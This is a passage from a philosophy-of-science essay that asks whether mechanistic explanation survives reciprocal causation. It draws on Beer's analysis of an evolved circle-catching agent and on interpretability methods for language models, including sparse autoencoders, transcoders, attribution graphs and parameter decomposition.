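2. A part makes a contribution of its own only if it has a distinct causal role that someone can identify.
3. Under continuous reciprocal causation, what each part does depends at every moment on the others, so no part has such a role.
4. Brains, bodies and environments influence one another in this way.
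5. Mechanistic explanation therefore fails for the behaviour they produce.

Wheeler himself states the third premise as a matter of degree. In a passage Zednik quotes from a 2005 book, he says that finding parts with distinct and robust roles becomes "progressively more difficult" as reciprocal causation increases.

The third premise is the weak one. The units in the two-unit network affect each other at every step, but we can still find out how unit 1 responds by holding unit 2 fixed. If unit 2 stays at 0, unit 1 goes from 1 to 0.75, then 0.5625, and eventually to 0. In the running network, unit 1 stops at 0.5 because unit 2 also moves to 0.5. In both cases, unit 1 moves a quarter of the way towards unit 2 at each step, so it has a definite role even though its activity depends on unit 2. But this network is linear and tiny, so the premise should be tested on a harder case.

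### An agent that catches circles

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The objects fall one at a time at a constant speed of 3, and the agent, a disc with a diameter of 30, slides left and right beneath them. Seven rays fan out from it over an angle of 30°. When a ray hits the object, it excites a sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. Apart from a scaling factor for the sensory neurons, all 14 neurons follow the rule

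τ_i ds_i/dt = −s_i + Σ_j w_ji σ(s_j + θ_j) + I_i

Here s_i is the state of neuron i, w_ji is the weight from neuron j, θ_j is a constant, and I_i is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the neuron's output. A neuron with a larger time constant τ_i responds more slowly.

Two more variables complete the system. They are the object's horizontal position x relative to the agent, and its height y:

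dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄)

dy/dt = −3

where o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the motor neurons. The system therefore has 16 variables. The neurons determine how the agent moves, the movement changes x, and x changes what the neurons receive.

Beer used a genetic algorithm to set the weights and time constants. It varied them at random and kept the versions that scored best on 24 falling objects. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on these and 97.08% on 10,000 new trials. The agent first centres the object in its view and then swings from side to side beneath it. With a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent stops underneath, but with a diamond it eventually makes a large movement away. Tests with other shapes showed that it relies mainly on width. It starts to avoid objects when they are wider than about 33, and the diamond is 42.4 wide.

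### Separating the agent from its surroundings

Beer first described how all 16 variables move together, but conceded that one could call this account mainly descriptive. To explain the movement, he divided the system into the effect of the object's relative position on the agent's motion and the effect of the agent's motion on that relative position.

The equation for x gives the second effect. To find the first, Beer held an object still at one point in the agent's view, which keeps the sensory input constant. The network then always settles at a fixed point, and the motor outputs there give the velocity that the agent would eventually adopt. Repeating this for every point produces a map called the *steady-state velocity field*. The agent moves to centre the object in some regions of the map, moves away from it in others, and comes to rest in a region in the middle. In a few places the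 network has more than one stable fixed point, so the velocity also depends on the network's earlier state.

A falling object doesn't stay at one point long enough for the neurons to settle, so the agent's velocity lags behind the velocity the map gives. This lag makes the agent swing from side to side. The agent heads for the object, overshoots because its neurons are still responding to where the object was, enters a centring region on the other side and turns back. A circle crosses the middle of the view three times. On the fourth approach, the circle enters the region of rest, the neurons have too little momentum to carry it out, and the agent catches it. For a diamond, the regions of avoidance are much larger and reach higher, and they push the agent away before it can come to rest.

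The map also predicts what the agent will do with objects it never met while evolving. The top of the region of rest rises in proportion to the object's width. As objects get wider, the region should therefore meet the third crossing, then the second, then the first, and the agent should start catching objects again each time. The agent did catch objects again at widths near 40, between about 48 and 54, and from about 59 upwards, and each range started close to where Beer's calculation had placed it.

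If the neurons responded instantly, then wherever the map gives a single velocity, x and y would have their own closed update rule, and we could ignore the neurons' states. Beer notes that this kind of division is mathematically rigorous only when the agent responds much faster than its input changes. This agent lacks that separation of time scales, which Simon's systems have. It even depends on its neurons' lag, because it discriminated much worse when Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants. The map therefore explains the agent only together with the lag. For example, the agent wrongly avoids some circles that enter the region of rest, because its neurons are in a different state when those circles arrive.

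### From the map to the neurons

Beer then used the interneurons to explain the map itself. One of the five, interneuron 10, is nearly always off, so he set it aside. Each of the other four excites one motor neuron and inhibits the other, which drives the agent away from the interneuron's own side. Beer drew a velocity field for each and added the four together. For circles, the sum closely matched the field of the whole network.

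The match can only be approximate because σ is nonlinear. For example, σ(1) + σ(1) is about 1.46, while σ(2) is about 0.88. The four contributions also aren't independent, since the interneurons inhibit one another and each field already includes the effects of the other three. The sum shows that the *settled* effects on movement nearly add up, but the neurons might behave differently in isolation.

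The timing of a catch depends on the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9. Interneuron 9 drives the swings in one direction, and sensory input normally shuts it off once the object has crossed to the other side. On the last swing, however, interneuron 12 becomes active early, inhibits interneuron 9 and drives the motor neurons the opposite way. Beer predicted that the agent would miss the circle if he cut the connection at that moment, and it did.

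| What Beer changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortened the interneurons' time constants | Discrimination became much worse |
| Made the diamond wider | The agent caught some widths and avoided others, roughly as predicted |
| Removed interneuron 10 | The score fell from 95.08% to 88.77% on circles, and from 99.38% to 99.18% on diamonds |
| Cut the connection from 12 to 9 during the last swing | The agent avoided circles |

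### Zednik's case for a mechanism

Zednik concludes that this is a mechanistic explanation in the language of dynamical systems. The mechanism has two working parts, the embodied brain and the environment. The velocity field describes what the embodied brain does, the equations of motion describe what the environment does, and the trajectories over the field show how they work together. The four interneurons form a smaller mechanism inside the embodied brain. On this reading, a differential equation, like an English sentence, can describe a mechanism, a law or something else. Beer later took a similar view of the mathematics, writing in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mere idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

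Zednik also argues that people could use the field to control the agent. Shrinking the region of rest should make the agent avoid more objects, including some it ought to catch, while expanding it into the surrounding regions of avoidance should make the agent catch more. Beer's experiments support this only indirectly, because a wider object enlarges both kinds of region. Cutting the connection provides better evidence, because it changed one thing at one time and had the effect that the proposed mechanism implied.

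Zednik's account implies that the mechanism extends beyond the agent. He relies on Craver's rule that a mechanism includes whatever is relevant to the phenomenon, and the swings occur only if movement changes the input. Bechtel, by contrast, argues that for mental phenomena the mechanism lies in the mind or brain, and that the environment supplies the conditions in which it works. The disagreement makes little practical difference for this agent, because either way an explanation has to include the object's motion.

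I think Beer's analysis refutes the third premise as a general claim. A part can have an identifiable role if we know how it would respond to each thing the other parts might do, even if they never stop affecting it. But such a role can become so complicated that it amounts to the full update rule. Beer's fields help because they replace 14 neural equations with a two-dimensional map, plus an account of the lag, but no one could draw such a map for a network with thousands of inputs. Zednik says that important questions remain about whether the method will work for larger and more realistic systems, where reciprocal causation is more common.

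In a single pass through an ordinary transformer, no layer affects an earlier one, so the layers do not influence one another reciprocally, however many there are. The influence becomes reciprocal when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

### Roles that depend on context

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston answers the same argument without relying on velocity fields. He says the argument's defenders assume a view of decomposition he calls *atomism*. According to atomism, we can specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and the functions of the parts explain the whole, never the other way round. Together these two ideas imply that each part does one thing, or very few things, wherever it is. Many discussions of near-decomposability treat this as the ideal, so they count an explanation as less mechanistic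 the more it has to mention the surrounding system.

Burnston agrees that complex systems do not fit this ideal, and that a part's function can change with events elsewhere, the timing of its interactions, or the structure of the network. Critics such as Silberstein and Chemero infer that decomposition therefore fails. Charles Rathkopf draws the same conclusion, and thinks that properties of the whole network explain what happens in such cases. One such property is *betweenness centrality*, the share of shortest paths between other points that pass through a given point, which researchers have used to explain traffic patterns. Burnston replies that only atomism fails. On his *contextualist* view, a part may have different functions in different contexts, and its interactions with other parts may help to determine which function it has, but we can still say what each part does within each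 context. He draws his examples from brain rhythms, which may allow the same neural tissue to serve several functions.

Beer's agent fits this view well. Interneuron 12 stops a swing by shutting off interneuron 9, but only on the last approach to a circle. Someone looking for a single function that interneuron 12 performs in every trial would miss this role.

If every moment counts as a new context, contextualism becomes true by definition, because every system is then decomposable and the list of roles is just a record of what happened. A context therefore has to recur, and we need to be able to recognise it without relying on the role we want to explain. "The last approach to a circle" meets both conditions, because it covers many trials and we can identify it from the positions of the agent and the object.

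### One kind of dynamics in two mechanisms

In *Mental Machines*, Barack (2019) says that neuroscientists explain a mental capacity by dividing it into functions, describing each function mathematically, and looking for a part of the brain whose activity follows the same mathematics. Barack calls this *componential dynamicism* and contrasts it with a systemic kind, which describes the whole and ignores its parts. The equation for the two moving fingers, for example, would fit just as well if a machine moved someone's fingers in the usual pattern, even though muscles and nerves would no longer be producing the movement. Barack treats the two kinds as ends of a scale, with most descriptions somewhere in between.

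He also separates the dynamics from the mechanism that has them. In one task, an animal watches moving dots and judges their direction. On a widely used account, neurons in a parietal area called LIP raise their firing rate as evidence builds up, until it reaches a threshold and the animal decides. In another task, an animal decides when to leave a patch of food, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex also builds up to a threshold. The same equation can describe both. But the first process takes hundreds of milliseconds within one trial, and the second takes tens of seconds over many trials, with a short burst of activity in each. Barack infers that the physiological mechanisms differ. Knowing the dynamics therefore tells us what function a part performs, but we need further evidence to learn how it does so. (Neuroscientists still dispute whether LIP neurons really build up gradually.)

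This method depends on choosing functions that the system really performs. In Beer's agent, "deciding" may not be one of them. Beer swapped circles and diamonds for each other at different times during the fall, and found that the swap could still affect the outcome until very late. He found no neural activity that corresponded to a decision, and none that represented the object's width.

### What the neurons carry information about

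Clark admired Beer's analysis but doubted that it would extend to more sophisticated agents. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, he points out that the analysis treats neural, bodily and environmental variables alike. But people sometimes do what they know is wrong, as when someone reads and understands a "Do Not Flush" sign and flushes anyway. Clark thinks that to explain this, we may have to distinguish influences that affect an action by changing the person's beliefs from those that affect it in other ways. The circle-catching agent cannot make this kind of mistake because it has no judgement apart from its movements.

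A later agent needed memory because it observed one falling object and then had to catch or avoid a second, depending on which was larger. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) summarises two analyses of this task. Dynamical analysis found that one neuron's state was correlated with the size of the first object, and that whether a different neuron switched on or off determined whether the agent caught the second. The other analysis used information theory to measure, at each time step, how much information a variable's value gives about an object. The variable can also be outside the agent. In one study of this task, evolved agents stored information in the environment, according to *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021).

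In a talk, *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer described the two approaches as different mathematical lenses and said that we should not ask which is right. They answer different questions. A trajectory shows how one trial unfolds, while a measure of information compares many trials, because a neuron's value can reveal an object's size only if that value varies with the size.

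Comparing trials can reveal similarities between networks that are not apparent from their weights. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* also describes simulated worms that steer by changes in salt concentration. Their neural parameters could differ greatly, but information about the change in concentration flowed through their networks in the same pattern. Like a unit's selectivity, this measure of information flow does not show whether the network uses the information. To find out, someone has to intervene, as Beer did when he cut the connection between interneurons 12 and 9.

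## Features as parts

Beer could explain the circle-catching agent in terms of its neurons because there were only 14 of them, and most had a clear effect on its movement. A language model has far more units, and many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to look for parts that each stand for one thing, such as the state of Texas, so that a few parts account for what the model does with any one input.

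### A dictionary of directions

The second network is often a *sparse autoencoder*. It takes the activation state x at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, turns it into a longer list of numbers f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the equations:

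f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ keeps every number in f at zero or above. Each of these numbers belongs to one *latent*, and each latent has its own column of W_dec, which is a direction in state space. The rebuilt state x̂ is thus a weighted sum of directions. (Many researchers call the latents "features", but that name assumes that each one matches something the model represents.) Training adjusts the matrices on states from a large amount of text so as to minimise

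L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The earlier example of superposition packed three features into two units, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has three latents that read and write along these directions. Its loss is the squared error plus λS, where S is the sum of the latents' values and λ = 0.1. If only feature 1 is active, the state is (1, 0) and the latents are (1, 0, 0). The rebuilt state is exact, and the loss is 0.1. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The rebuilt state is (0.25, 0.43), which is half as long as it should be. The squared error is 0.25, and the loss is 0.35.

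Now suppose that the autoencoder has six latents, one for each feature and one for each pair of features, with directions 60° apart. If each latent doubles its reading and subtracts 1, it takes the value 1 for a state in its own direction and 0 for a state in any of the other five directions. The state (0.5, 0.87) now activates only the latent for "1 and 2 together". This larger autoencoder has a lower loss, 0.1, although the network still represents only three features.

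### From describing a state to explaining a change

An autoencoder describes a state but has no rule for computing the next one. Suppose someone trains one autoencoder on the states before an MLP layer and another on the states after it. To work out how the first set of latents leads to the second, they have to rebuild the state, run it through the MLP's thousands of units, and encode the result. The autoencoders therefore don't explain the MLP's computation, which is what needed explaining. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly writes that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

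A *transcoder* has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

The transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP. Its output goes into the residual stream, where the latents of later transcoders read it. If latent s writes along the direction d and latent t reads along the direction e, then s contributes a_s(d · e) to the input of t. For example, with a_s = 2, d = (1, 0.5) and e = (0.8, −0.6), the dot product is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and s raises the input to t by 1. So d · e acts as a weight between the two latents. If we leave attention aside, the latents have their own update rule with the same form as the rule for units, a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function.

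At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

ŷ(l) = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using many latents. The largest versions had 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

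Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their latents can write to many layers. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of latents that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only latents in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the model itself works this way, the shorter explanation omits that interaction.

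The form of the rule limits what the latents can do in a single step. For example, a latent that should detect that two numbers add up to 5 receives one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5. Addition therefore needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that provide this step, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

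### How to build an attribution graph

Transcoders replace only the MLP layers. In the attention layers, each token position draws on earlier positions with weights that the model computes from the text, and these weights (the *attention pattern*) are themselves a nonlinear function of the state. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs, and the factors by which it rescales vectors between layers.
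2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder. At every layer and token position, add an *error term* equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their recorded values.
4. Draw a node for each input token, active latent, error term and likely output token. Draw an edge from s to t with the strength a_s w, where w adds up every linear path from s to t, including paths through the frozen attention layers.
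5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The result is an *attribution graph*. After the third step, the only nonlinear function left is the one inside the latents, so the input to each latent is exactly the sum of its incoming edges (plus any constant term). The output also matches the model's exactly, but only because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same procedure on other models, points out that the error terms do this only for the given input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they mark places where something in the model affected the answer but the graph doesn't explain where it came from.

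For the last step, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, then A² gives the combined strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers usually group latents with similar roles by hand.

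### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

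In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas latents both activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct shortcut alongside these two steps.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against the real model by suppressing groups of latents, which means pushing them below their normal values. They had chosen and labeled the groups beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

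Some of the agreement between graph and model in such tests is automatic because the procedure fixes the activations in certain layers. Changes in the final answer are better evidence, and the answer "Sacramento" is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state.

### How much of the model the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published cases are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

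A harder test drops the error terms and runs the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts, counting only prompts where the original was correct and at most 80% confident. It used 88 latents per token on average, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 235 latents per token, with an error of 21.7%.

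Ameisen and colleagues also score the graphs themselves. The *completeness* score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement* score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. Suppose a token activates one latent, which activates a second, which promotes the answer, and that both latents and the answer get 10% of their input from errors. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, because the error-free shares multiply along the path. On one representative prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The distribution of a cross-layer transcoder's active latents over the layers makes a smaller difference. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares designs that use 360 active latents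 per token. Choosing them across all layers together, instead of layer by layer, raised average completeness over 100 prompts from 0.894 to 0.902 and average replacement from 0.577 to 0.617.

Neither score measures whether the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the internal state of both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). But the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are thus more reliable for individual steps than for long chains of steps.

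The simplified circuits that people interpret can capture much less than the full graph. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study by Marks and colleagues in which the interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model.

Frozen attention is the most obvious gap. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended there because that "Sally" also followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added this step to the graphs. The strength of attention between two positions depends on products of latents at one position with latents at the other, so one can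 attribute it to pairs of latents. This is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas an update rule should hold for all prompts. The weights d · e between latents do not depend on the prompt, but they are hard to use as such a rule because millions of latents share one residual stream. Almost every pair of latents has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections of a latent that promoted the names of games made no sense. The strongest connections became easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues gave more weight to pairs that are often active together. But this correction hides the connection when one latent always suppresses another, because the two are never active together.

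Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that in 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind jointly replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. The method therefore isn't limited to one company's models, but this doesn't establish that its latents are the right parts.

### Splitting, absorption and the choice of size

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each latent covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specific latents, an effect called *feature splitting*. In an earlier case, a latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three in a larger autoencoder, including one for letters and another for digits.

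A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to activate for some of the specific cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents "U.S. city" and "New York" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. Two latents with these directions incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the same state with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a New York latent that includes being a U.S. city, and the general latent does not activate for New York. If a later layer uses whether something is a U.S. city, a rule written in terms of these latents has to list New York separately.

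Leask and colleagues asked whether any size of autoencoder gives the right list of parts. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members do not divide further. They took autoencoders of different sizes for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and added individual latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some improved the rebuilt states, so the smaller autoencoder was missing information. Others made the rebuilt states worse because they duplicated information it already had. These latents could only be swapped in for similar ones in the smaller autoencoder.

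To test whether latents are atomic, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of an existing autoencoder's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The researchers explain this with an example in which a small autoencoder uses six latents to represent three colours and three shapes. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, so it needs only one latent for a blue square instead of two.

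So a larger dictionary finds features that a smaller one misses, but it also creates latents that combine features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. That advice is reasonable for finding out which latents affect an answer, but less satisfying for identifying the model's parts, because the sparsity penalty favours combined latents whether or not the model uses the combination as a unit. Some researchers have proposed autoencoders that learn general and specific latents together, which avoids having to choose a single level.

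### When latents turn out to be units

Dictionaries of the same size also differ from one another, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed leads to different latents. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) lists this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with splitting, absorption, duplicates and latents that are never active.

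Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, counted how many of a transcoder's latents closely matched a latent in a second transcoder with a different seed. They also counted how many closely matched a single MLP unit in both read and write directions.

| Latents in the transcoder | Found again with another seed | Match a single unit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
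| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 30% of the latents in the smallest transcoder had a match in the second transcoder, but only about 2% of those in the largest did. Latents that match a single unit were stable, and over 90% of them appeared again. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these latents correspond reliably to something in the MLP. Their table supports this better for small transcoders than for large ones. With a million latents, more than half of those that appeared again did not match any single unit, so single units seem to miss some stable structure.

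Latents that match units also account for about half of all latent activity or more in the later layers of the models tested, although there are very few of them in the early layers. This renews the case for using units as parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active units for each token and trained one extra linear map to correct the result. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore makes little difference to what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found units worse than transcoders on every measure, but they did not use the extra map.

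Transcoder latents are still better than units at detecting very specific things. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the unit that best detected it, then looked at the text that most activated each. The latent responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the unit almost never did. Units are also hard to interpret when weakly active, because they then respond to several unrelated things.

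### A number on a curve

All these methods assume that a feature is a single direction that can be more or less active. This assumption does not fit some quantities. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width, such as old e-mails. The model receives tokens rather than letters on a page, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

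Ten latents respond to the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for instance, and another from about 45 to 65. The model's average states for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variation. The ten latents mark points along this curve. The model's estimate lies between these points, and the two or three active latents together determine where.

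In a simplified version with only two dimensions, each character could move a point 2° around a circle. The count c is then at the angle 2c°, and the line width w is at 2w°. Rotating the point for the count forward by 10° and taking its dot product with the point for the width gives cos(2(w − c − 5)°), which is largest when five characters remain. An attention head can do this, since it compares positions by transforming vectors and taking dot products. In the model, several heads rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, each by a different amount. With 20 characters left, the dot product in the simplified version is still 0.87, so a single circle distinguishes nearby counts poorly, which suggests why the real curve needs more dimensions.

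Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the state's position in the six dimensions with the average position for a different count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The rule is much shorter when written with the curve than with latents. With the curve, the space left is the width minus the count, whereas a rule written with latents needs a table of which count and width latents together activate which latents for the space left. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax", but they do not recommend giving up latents. They had first looked for the relevant quantities without latents and made little progress, because the model does not cleanly represent the quantities they were looking for. They learned what to look for from the latents. The curve was also fairly easy to draw because a count is a known quantity with an obvious order, and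 nobody knows the equivalent for something like a refusal.

### Dividing the weights instead

A transcoder is a new network that imitates part of an old one, so its parts may not exist in the original. The alternative is to divide up the weights the model already has. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

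- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible are needed to produce the output for any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means matrices of low rank in few layers.

The two-unit network shows why such components are operations. Its weight matrix is the sum of two parts of rank 1, one that keeps the sum of the activations and one that halves their difference. For the state (1, 1), the difference is zero, so removing the second part doesn't change the result. For (1, −1), the sum is zero, so the first part can be removed instead. In general, a matrix of rank 1 has the form uvᵀ and turns a state x into u(v · x), which is u scaled by how far the state extends along v. Unlike a latent in an autoencoder, which indicates only that something is present, a part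 like this also specifies what happens next.

The best division depends on the inputs, however. If the network only ever receives the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), every input needs both of the parts above. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would be better, since each input would then need only one part. So this method does not automatically solve the problem of choosing among decompositions, but it does tie the choice to how the network is used.

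Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that stored more features than it had dimensions. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with rank-1 matrices, each belonging to one weight matrix. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a third version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

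VPD trains a further network to predict which parts matter for each token. It then tests these predictions by weakening the supposedly unimportant parts in many combinations, including some that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible. This is meant to prevent splitting. VPD could otherwise use a separate part for each training example, each giving the right output on its own, but the test may leave other parts switched on, and adding their outputs makes the result wrong. The test seems to work. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times their main setting, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more latents whenever more were available.

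In the main VPD decomposition, about 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. With all the parts switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the parts that mattered, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. VPD also handles attention, which transcoders do not. One pair of parts makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. The pair is spread over several attention heads, so looking at one head at a time would have missed it.

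When Bushnaq and colleagues searched longer for harmful combinations, they found sets of "unimportant" parts whose removal changed the output drastically, so some of those parts evidently matter in rare combinations. VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective. The approach also assumes that a model uses only a few of its mechanisms at a time. One commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are sparse enough for this, but allowed that small ones might still have good sparse explanations.

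The two approaches have begun to converge. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each part of a weight matrix by the direction it reads, the direction it writes, and the contexts in which it matters, so features become what is passed between weights. For now, researchers still have to use transcoders or units to trace an answer in a large model. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is more than 40,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

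Even for their small model, Bushnaq and colleagues do not yet have a full rule for how the parts produce the output. They drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly one part influenced another on a given input. Nobody could calculate the output from such a graph without also running the model, because the MLP units still combine the contributions of several parts nonlinearly. They have started to study these combinations. Their first results suggest the combinations may be simpler than the worst case, but they call this far from definitive.

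## Following activity through layers and tokens

An attribution graph breaks one answer down into features and the links between them. Researchers can also follow a language model's whole state as it changes, as they do with recurrent networks. With a transformer, they first have to decide what counts as time, because its states are ordered both by layer and by token.

### Layer order and token order

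Let x(l, t) be the residual stream vector at token position t after l layers. Each attention layer computes and stores keys and values at every position, and later positions read them. The vector x(l+1, t) therefore depends on x(l, t) and on the vectors x(l, s) at earlier positions s. Information from a late layer at one position can reach an early layer at the next only through the token the model writes. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the state computed at one token is the starting point for the next.

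This limits how many steps can build on one another. A recurrent network can take one such step for every token it reads, but in one pass through a 32-layer transformer there are at most 32, however long the text. (Models with recurrent layers, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, also have an update rule that runs along the text.)

Some tools for recurrent networks also work across layers. One can plot the path of the state, look for the directions in which it varies most, and disturb it to see what happens. Fixed points are harder to carry over, because each layer has its own weights. Suppose the state is a single number, h. Layer 1 turns h into 0.5h + 1, and layer 2 turns h into 0.5h. Layer 1 has a stable fixed point at 2, and layer 2 has one at 0. A state of 2 passes through layer 1 unchanged, but layer 2 then halves it, so the state doesn't come to rest at either fixed point.

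### Reading predictions from unfinished states

To make a prediction, a transformer multiplies the vector from its last layer by an *unembedding matrix*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the vectors at earlier layers, a method called the *logit lens*.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that the logit lens sets to zero everything the later layers would add. The *tuned lens* estimates these additions instead. For each layer, researchers train a matrix and a constant vector to estimate the final prediction from the intermediate state as accurately as possible.

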